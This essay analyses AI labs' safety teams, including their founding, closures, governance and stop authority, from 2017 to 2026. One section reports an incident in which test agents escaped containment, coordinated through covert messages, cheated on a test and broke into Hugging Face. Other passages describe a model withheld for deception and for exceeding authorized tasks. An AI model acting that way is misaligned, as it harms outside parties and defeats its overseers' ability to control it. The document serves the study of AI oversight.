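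Success stories can mislead in the other direction, because companies such as DuPont and the boiler insurer HSB publish their own histories and have an incentive to emphasize foresight. Even 95 companies without accidents don't prove that their safety teams worked. Cautious founders might create a safety team early and also choose a safer design, and the team would then get credit for accidents the design prevented.

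Dobbin and Sutton surveyed a large sample of employers that were not chosen for their accidents, which reduces selection bias. But their questionnaire recorded only whether an office existed, while a case history can show whom a safety officer warned and what happened next. The most useful evidence has both strengths and comes from comparing similar groups within one well-documented organization. Camp Detrick's infection records are a rare example. They cover buildings with and without safety cabinets in the same years, including buildings where nobody fell ill.

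## When did the leading AI labs create, merge and close their safety teams?

OpenAI had safety researchers by 2017, about three years before it unveiled the language model GPT-3. It founded its two best-known safety teams, Superalignment and Preparedness, in 2023, after it had released ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4. Superalignment lasted ten months. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president who also oversees research, and in August it denied a newspaper report that it had disbanded Preparedness.

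Several other labs also had safety staff years before they released a chatbot. Some of those staff worked on older problems, such as biased software and misuse of personal data, so having safety staff early did not always mean a lab was preparing for the new technology.

### Safety as a founding purpose

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit. By July 2017, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were working on safety there. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists a paper they wrote with researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, on training AI from human preferences. In this method, a person compares two examples of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the system.

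OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. Early safety research therefore helped bring about the first mass deployment of the technology, which suggests that a safety team can help a company release products as well as slow it down. The researchers also had some influence on what OpenAI built, although they were not a separate office that checked it.

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. GPT-3 followed in mid-2020, and within about a year Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Anthropic among the new AI safety organizations of 2021.

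Anthropic's safety researchers had about two years to work before the company released its first public model, Claude, in March 2023. Safety was Anthropic's founding purpose, but a purpose shared by all staff is not a separate safety function, just as shared responsibility for safety was not one on the Atlas missile program. In September 2023, Anthropic named a co-founder who had other duties to oversee its main safety policy. Its safety function therefore came before Claude's release if one counts the research, but six months after it if one counts that role.

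DeepMind is harder to classify. Co-founder Shane Legg warned publicly about advanced AI in the company's early years, and he co-wrote the 2017 paper, which appeared more than five years before Google released its chatbot Bard. In February 2024, about two months after the first Gemini model, Google DeepMind gathered much of this work into an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, which was more a reorganization of existing staff than a new effort.

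### Companies that added it later

Microsoft and Meta were already large businesses when they hired people to work on the hazards of AI. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that users taught to post abuse within a day of its release. The company set up a committee on AI ethics in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Tay could plausibly have prompted these steps, but concern about face recognition and biased software was also growing at the time.

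Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023. The next month it closed a smaller team that had helped designers apply its ethical principles to products, while keeping the Office of Responsible AI.

Meta created its Responsible AI team in 2019, after scandals over personal data and political content on Facebook. In November 2023, four months after releasing Llama 2, Meta broke up the team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. OpenAI carried out a similar merger in 2026.

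xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced itself in July 2023 and named the director of an outside safety organization as an adviser. It released its chatbot Grok about four months later. An adviser whose main job is elsewhere is not a safety function, so this date shows only that the founders had sought advice.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed an international set of frontier safety commitments at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, 14 months after releasing its ChatGLM chatbot. The signing gives little information about who inside the company was responsible for meeting the commitments.

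| Lab | Early safety work | Milestone | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Researchers at work by July 2017 | GPT-3, mid-2020 | 35 months before |
| Google DeepMind | Researchers at work by July 2017 | Bard, March 2023 | 68 months before |
| Anthropic | Company founded in 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | 2 years before |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI, 2019 | Bing chatbot, February 2023 | 3 to 4 years before |
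| Meta | Responsible AI team, 2019 | First Llama model, February 2023 | 3 to 4 years before |
| xAI | Outside adviser, July 2023 | Grok, November 2023 | 4 months before |
| Zhipu AI | Signed commitments, May 2024 | ChatGLM, March 2023 | 14 months after |

The table compares different things, from a research group to a signature. Microsoft and Meta look early partly because their staff were responding to AI products that already had millions of users, such as software that ranks posts or recognizes faces, but they were late relative to those products. The health physicists at Los Alamos had a similar problem when they prepared for slow exposure to radiation and then faced sudden bursts.

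### OpenAI's teams of 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, seven months after releasing ChatGPT and nearly four months after GPT-4. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI justified the team by forecasting that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade. Existing training methods relied on people to judge an AI's work, and the company expected this to fail once people could no longer understand that work.

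OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to expand its work. Getting there involved three tasks:

1. Use AI to help people judge answers they could not assess alone, and study how a model behaves on tasks nobody can supervise.
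2. Search automatically for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the tests catch the worst of them.

OpenAI began this work before July 2023. Superalignment absorbed an existing alignment team, whose head, Jan Leike, became co-leader with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Superalignment was also only partly a safety function, because it mostly did research for systems that did not yet exist, while other groups handled the safety of ChatGPT.

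OpenAI announced its Preparedness team that October, 11 months after ChatGPT and seven months after GPT-4. This team was closer to a safety function in the usual sense. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, its job was to measure dangerous abilities in new models and protect against catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and AI that copies itself and adapts without human help. The team would also write a policy linking what a model could do to the precautions OpenAI had to take.

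OpenAI again gave a forecast of harm as its reason, but politics probably affected the timing. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned the voluntary commitments that leading labs had made in July and the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit. A company that wanted to show progress at the summit had a reason to announce a team beforehand.

The team's leader, Aleksander Madry, also faced the same problem as the Reactor Safeguard Committee, which could review only the accidents somebody had imagined. OpenAI invited the public to suggest overlooked ways of misusing AI and offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entrants. It received hundreds of entries, and the winning ideas included interfering with aircraft through their radio frequencies and altering hospital patients' doses. About 70 percent of entrants stressed the danger that AI would help people persuade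 or radicalize others.

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023, and the company gave up looking for a replacement. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relays a report in The Information, OpenAI divided the field between three teams. For a few months, Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Preparedness on dangerous abilities in the next models, and Superalignment on superhuman AI.

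### Closures from 2024 on

Superalignment was the first of the safety teams to close. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and moved the remaining members into its wider research groups. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days later the company announced a board safety committee and disclosed that it was training its next frontier model. Criticism of the closure probably prompted the committee, though the new model also gave the board a reason to look at safety. The committee could not replace a research team, because its role was to review the company's safety practices and make recommendations.

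More safety researchers left OpenAI that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. His figures are one former employee's estimate. The departures had also begun before OpenAI closed Superalignment, so the closure can explain only some of them.

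On September 25, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a mission alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026. Achiam became "chief futurist". The team did not look for hazards in particular models, so its closure probably affected product safety less than its name suggests.

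OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI.

Preparedness survived these closures but kept changing leaders. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded Madry and had moved to other work by spring 2025. Around then, OpenAI consolidated safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman warned applicants they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". Dylan Scandinaro took the job in February 2026, according to Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), and no longer held it by mid-August.

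The company has had three heads of preparedness in less than three years, whereas the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight. Each new head has to learn the company's models and earn its researchers' trust.

The table lists changes to OpenAI's safety teams alongside the company's main releases. Codex, the coding agent OpenAI launched in May 2025, represents the first widely used AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

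| Date | Change at OpenAI | Approximate gap from a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Superalignment founded | 7 months after ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | Preparedness founded | 7 months after GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | Superalignment closed | 14 months after GPT-4 |
| September 2024 | Mission alignment founded | 8 months before Codex |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed | 7 months before Codex |
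| Early 2026 | Mission alignment closed | 5 months before GPT-5.6 |
| July 10, 2026 | Merger of safety and research reported | Same week as GPT-5.6 |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness divided by subject; closure disputed | 3 weeks after GPT-5.6 |

No lab created a team on this list in response to agents. OpenAI already had Preparedness and Safety Systems when Codex came out, and its later changes mostly reorganized existing staff.

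### Research and safety under one executive

On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization. Heidecke had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and had taken over the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose title changed from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

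Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo quoted by the Wired reporter Zeff. He wrote that the company was training models faster and had greatly shortened the time between releases, which created "bigger coordination challenges" for safety than ever. In a statement, Chen added that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

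A hypothetical example illustrates Chen's point about speed. If a team needs six weeks to test a model, the tests take up about a quarter of a six-month development cycle but more than two thirds of a two-month one. In the shorter cycle, safety staff who wait for a finished model have little time to ask for changes, and each delay holds up a larger part of the company's work.

OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 the same week. The company said the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier ones. The safety teams were therefore unlikely to have less work, but they were losing experienced people. Achiam told colleagues that week that he would leave after nine years of safety research, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal also left in July. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year.

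These exits were part of a wider turnover at OpenAI, which was preparing to go public. Its chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer also left that summer. One person familiar with the changes told Axios that they were an overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some of the commercial executives, but it does not explain why so many senior safety staff left within a few weeks.

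According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. It therefore did not replace a long-standing independent office.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and later obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", linked it to its own agents on July 20 and said so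 publicly the next day.

Wired reported the merger of research and safety a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, so the break-in cannot have triggered the merger. The merger cannot be blamed for the break-in either, because the agents had begun leaving unauthorized messages for one another on May 12, about two months earlier.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant these messages were. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after the team noticed the activity, which left time to alert someone who could act. OpenAI later acknowledged weaknesses in how it passed on such warnings and promised clearer rules for who must respond.

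The agents got out during a test that OpenAI ran partly to decide what safeguards its models needed. OpenAI's Preparedness team had listed cyberattacks among its concerns when OpenAI founded it 33 months earlier. But the internal test lacked many of the protections that OpenAI applied to its public products. The company's safety measures were strongest at the point of release, and it had not yet released these models.

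OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) and moving staff to security, safety and alignment. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* mentions later reports of similar behavior by models from Anthropic and Meta, so the problem was probably not specific to how OpenAI organized its teams.

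### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, about ten days after admitting its agents' part in the break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas of work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its share sale.

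An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim on August 18, telling several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, who all reported to Jain, its head of safety.

News organizations responded to the denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologized for inaccurate information and said it understood that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) added the denial to an article for The Next Web but left the original text in place, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Constantin also acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

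In both accounts, the work continues under senior people who each cover a subject, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. OpenAI named no successor to Scandinaro in its statement, which fits the newspaper's description of a group without its own head, but a team can keep its staff and purpose under a new manager.

Someone still has to put the separate assessments together. A model might be slightly too weak to be dangerous in biology and slightly too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity, so two specialists could each approve it. A person who saw both results might worry about a user who combined the skills, for example by breaking into a laboratory's computers to steal a recipe. Constantin argued that "no single team now holds the whole picture." OpenAI says Jain does, but Jain also runs the rest of safety,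 whereas combining the assessments was a main job of the head of preparedness.

By the definition used for the earlier cases, OpenAI still had a safety function in August 2026, because it had a named head of safety with staff. Neither side described in detail how those staff spent their time, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still had a function dedicated to catastrophic risk.

### The dismissals of October

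OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies several times. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in, and it gave no details. Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her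 access to that email for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it.

In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit outside auditors' access. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished misconduct or unwelcome openness. The effect on colleagues may be similar either way, because safety staff who do not know what they are allowed to share are likely to tell outsiders less, even when sharing is permitted.

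The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, also appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which supervises safety throughout the company. Christiano worked on learning from human preferences at OpenAI in 2017, and later founded a research organization and evaluated frontier models for the US government. He knows the technology far better than most directors, but as a committee member he depends on the company's staff to report what is going wrong.

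### Lost independence or better design?

OpenAI's leaders say that merging safety with research lets safety staff influence a model while engineers are still building it. CTech reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, defended the summer's changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The break-in partly supports this argument, because OpenAI had concentrated its protections on released products and the trouble started during training, months before any release. Safety staff who worked with the training teams every day might have recognized the agents' messages in May.

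Critics see a conflict of interest when one executive is responsible for both research and safety. That executive has to weigh a promising model against a warning about it, and may never have to defend the choice to anyone outside research. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness when they depended on the programs they checked. OpenAI's history also raises the concern that safety researchers will leave after a merger. In 2024 the company also said it was moving the remaining Superalignment staff into its wider research, and a few months later Kokotajlo said about half of its AGI safety researchers had left.

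The break-in also supports the critics in one respect. Employees close to the work noticed the messages in May, but the information did not reach the people leading the response in July. More safety staff inside research teams would have helped only if someone also had the job of collecting their warnings and acting on them. A central team or a head of safety with enough time and staff can do that.

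OpenAI could have followed the Aerospace Corporation's example by having safety staff work beside the people training its models but report to someone outside research. Chen's reasons, faster training and earlier involvement, explain why safety staff should work more closely with the researchers, but not why both groups need the same boss.

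## What can the safety functions of AI labs stop?

OpenAI staff who assess a new model can only advise on its release, but a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt it. Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive and a designated safety officer, and Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed important work for safety reasons in 2026, but neither has described a case in which safety staff overruled the chief executive.

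### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework*, which it last revised in April 2025, to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI without human help. A model with "High" ability could make a known kind of severe harm much more likely, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" ability could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

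The decision has five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and report the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned safeguards and the group judges whether they are sufficient.
4. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, who makes the final decision.
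5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore has access to information but can only advise. OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and under the rules it cannot "filibuster". The leaders also appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible for each release and prevents advisers from blocking a model by refusing to give an opinion. But a member who often recommends delays might not be reappointed.

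The board committee gained more power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticized the restructuring, one concession allows the committee to require safeguards or halt a model's release. Directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security.

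The committee has used this kind of power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee has real authority to stop a model, although his account leaves out which models it delayed, for how long and why.

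The committee's main weakness is that it depends on the company for information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own. In September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Even with Paul Christiano's expertise, a few directors cannot repeat the company's tests. NASA's old headquarters safety office had the same weakness.

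### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Staff experts write the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the report is adequate and what it means for development and release.

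The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or release a model, which puts the post at the level of required sign-off. The post would have stop authority if the officer's refusal could override the chief executive, but the policy does not specify what happens when the two disagree.

The officer has usually held another important job at the same time. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that in October 2024 Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, took over the role from Sam McCandlish, co-founder and chief technology officer. A co-founder is harder to ignore than a junior safety manager. But a chief science officer also has reasons to want the next model finished, so the arrangement has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one executive. Anthropic partly allows for this by also sending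 any complaint about the officer's conduct to a board member.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside Anthropic's management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and were given the power to elect a majority of its board. They normally receive the risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The trustees and the board must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous.

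That exception resembles a NASA waiver, and someone other than the managers who want it must agree to it. OpenAI has a similar exception. It may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that three conditions hold:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- OpenAI announces it publicly;
- OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

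These conditions limit what the company may do more strictly than Anthropic's do, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and the board can reverse it.

In April 2026, the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. They may therefore finish after Anthropic has acted, although the company hopes to complete these reviews before the board finishes its own.

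### A promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic weakened one of its most important commitments in February 2026. Under earlier versions of its policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to do the latter by itself.

Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company may lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and lacks a strong argument that the model is safe.

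But a company rarely has a clear lead in a close race, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the new risk reports at least allow Anthropic to tell the public that the industry's overall risk is too high, even if it decides to proceed. That could help legislators, but it would not stop the model.

### Google DeepMind's councils

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind set warning levels below each dangerous threshold. When a model reaches one, staff write a response plan for approval by a suitable corporate body, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, or a trust and compliance council at Google, the parent company.

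If a model crosses the threshold itself, Google DeepMind can make it generally available only after one of these bodies accepts the safety case, a written argument that the risks are under control. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to some large deployments inside Google.

The councils' sign-off is formally required, but their members are company executives and employees. Shane Legg, who leads the AGI Safety Council, is also Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Without an example of a council refusing a model, outsiders cannot tell whether one could do so against senior management's wishes.

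| Body | Strongest power over a model | Step on the ladder of authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards and whether to release | Advice, with access to test results |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halts a release | Stop authority |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves decisions alongside the chief executive | Required sign-off |
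| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve reports that rely on marginal risk | Required sign-off, in that case only |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Accept or reject the safety case | Required sign-off |

No lab has an independent technical authority of the kind *Columbia*'s investigators recommended. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the safety rules and the company's leaders approve them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic's rules are therefore harder for managers to change alone, but the people who build the models still draft the changes.

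### Stopping an AI that is already running

A release decision can take weeks, whereas an AI agent can do serious damage in hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much faster procedure that the company introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each word or fragment of a word.
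2. More powerful automated investigators check anything suspicious, including the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read.
3. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop, the opposite of how NASA's managers treated it during *Columbia*'s last flight. OpenAI's new rule would have been useful on June 27, when its staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test. That was two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. According to Not For Private Gain, the staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

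Safety staff still share the power to pause with researchers, and OpenAI's description does not specify who prevails if they disagree. Pausing also works only if someone has connected the detectors. In 2026, outside evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. By August, the company required monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, with rewards for good results.) In November, the company added Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page describes as a way to "track and stop AI workloads".

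### The missing fifth of computing power

A safety function also needs computing power for its research. In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had never come close to giving its Superalignment team the fifth of its computing power it had promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune this, and said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

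The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company had 100 units of computing power that year and tripled its total every year, it could keep the same promise by giving its safety team a constant 20 units. The team's share would then fall from 20 percent in 2023 to about 7 percent in 2024, about 2 percent in 2025 and less than 1 percent in 2026.

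OpenAI's newer monitoring rules avoid this problem by tying the computing power for monitoring to how much the monitored models are used. In August 2026 the company estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models. If OpenAI runs twice as many monitored models, it must also use about twice as much computing power to monitor them. A manager could still reduce that amount, but only by leaving some models unmonitored or monitoring them less thoroughly, and either is easier to notice than a refused request for processors.

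The two 20 percent figures are not comparable because Superalignment's share was for research on future AI, while the monitoring budget covers existing models. Spending on monitoring may prevent a break-in soon without helping anyone understand much more capable models later.

### OpenAI's delays of 2026

OpenAI's first major delay of 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical cyberattack skills. The company paused training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted its largest frontier training run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI announced the decisions without identifying who had made them.

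The pause also exposed a gap in the safety framework. OpenAI had said it would update the document before any model reached a Critical level, but it had not done so by August 7, when it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It therefore had to design the stricter safeguards after the model already existed, a weakness typical of fly-fix-fly. Not For Private Gain argues that a framework updated only after a serious incident is failing at its purpose, though it credits OpenAI with recognizing the problem and slowing down.

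In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

This is stronger evidence of a working safety process than the August pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over test results, apparently before the model had harmed anyone. But Jain, who explained the decision, did not necessarily make it. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a chosen deputy decides on releases, so the safety staff probably supplied the evidence and a senior executive accepted it. The case also doesn't show what would have happened if that executive had disagreed.

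In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Amodei announced the delay in the second part of an essay whose first part, in September, called for slowing AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

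Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

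Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If 100 people spend only the six weeks on this work, they will contribute about 11.5 person-years.

Amodei announced the delay as the company's decision and did not say whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or other safety staff had asked for it. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic's chief executive will accept one, but not that its safety staff could impose one. A chief executive can order a pause quickly, without having to persuade the managers responsible for the schedule, but the same chief executive or a successor can also end it.

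### How much time does a delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled Anthropic's six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is probably this low partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and other companies did not stop.

In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with him about how much time safety research needs. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete stop neither practical nor desirable.

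Anthropic's other measure may cause a longer delay. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research on more capable AI. Using the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay can be longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to every new model. It is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

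These estimates concern a different outcome from the two-to-three-day figure, and all of them depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research. They also measure only time. The delay could be worth far more than two or three days if Anthropic uses its six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, but even a much longer delay could achieve little if it finds no better protection.

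### What the new laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that affect how labs organize safety. The state laws mainly require companies to describe their precautions and report serious incidents.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal governance; protect whistleblowers; report critical incidents within 15 days |
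| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

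None of the duties in the table gives a lab's safety staff stop authority. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but it is an outside regulator. A company could obey all four laws even if its safety staff only gave advice.

The EU comes closest to prescribing an internal structure. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance, divides responsibility much like the three lines of defense. Regulators presume that a company has met this part of the code if, among other things, it gives oversight to a board committee and monitoring to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

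OpenAI's vice president of research and safety would not fit that description of the monitoring role, but the company could assign the role to someone else. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU code, gives oversight in Europe to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. The document does not name the person responsible for monitoring.

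### Do laws lead to stronger safety functions?

The main labs had safety policies before these laws took effect, so the laws did not create their safety functions. The laws may still stop a company from quietly abandoning its safety function. A lab that publishes its procedures under California's law can face penalties for breaking them.

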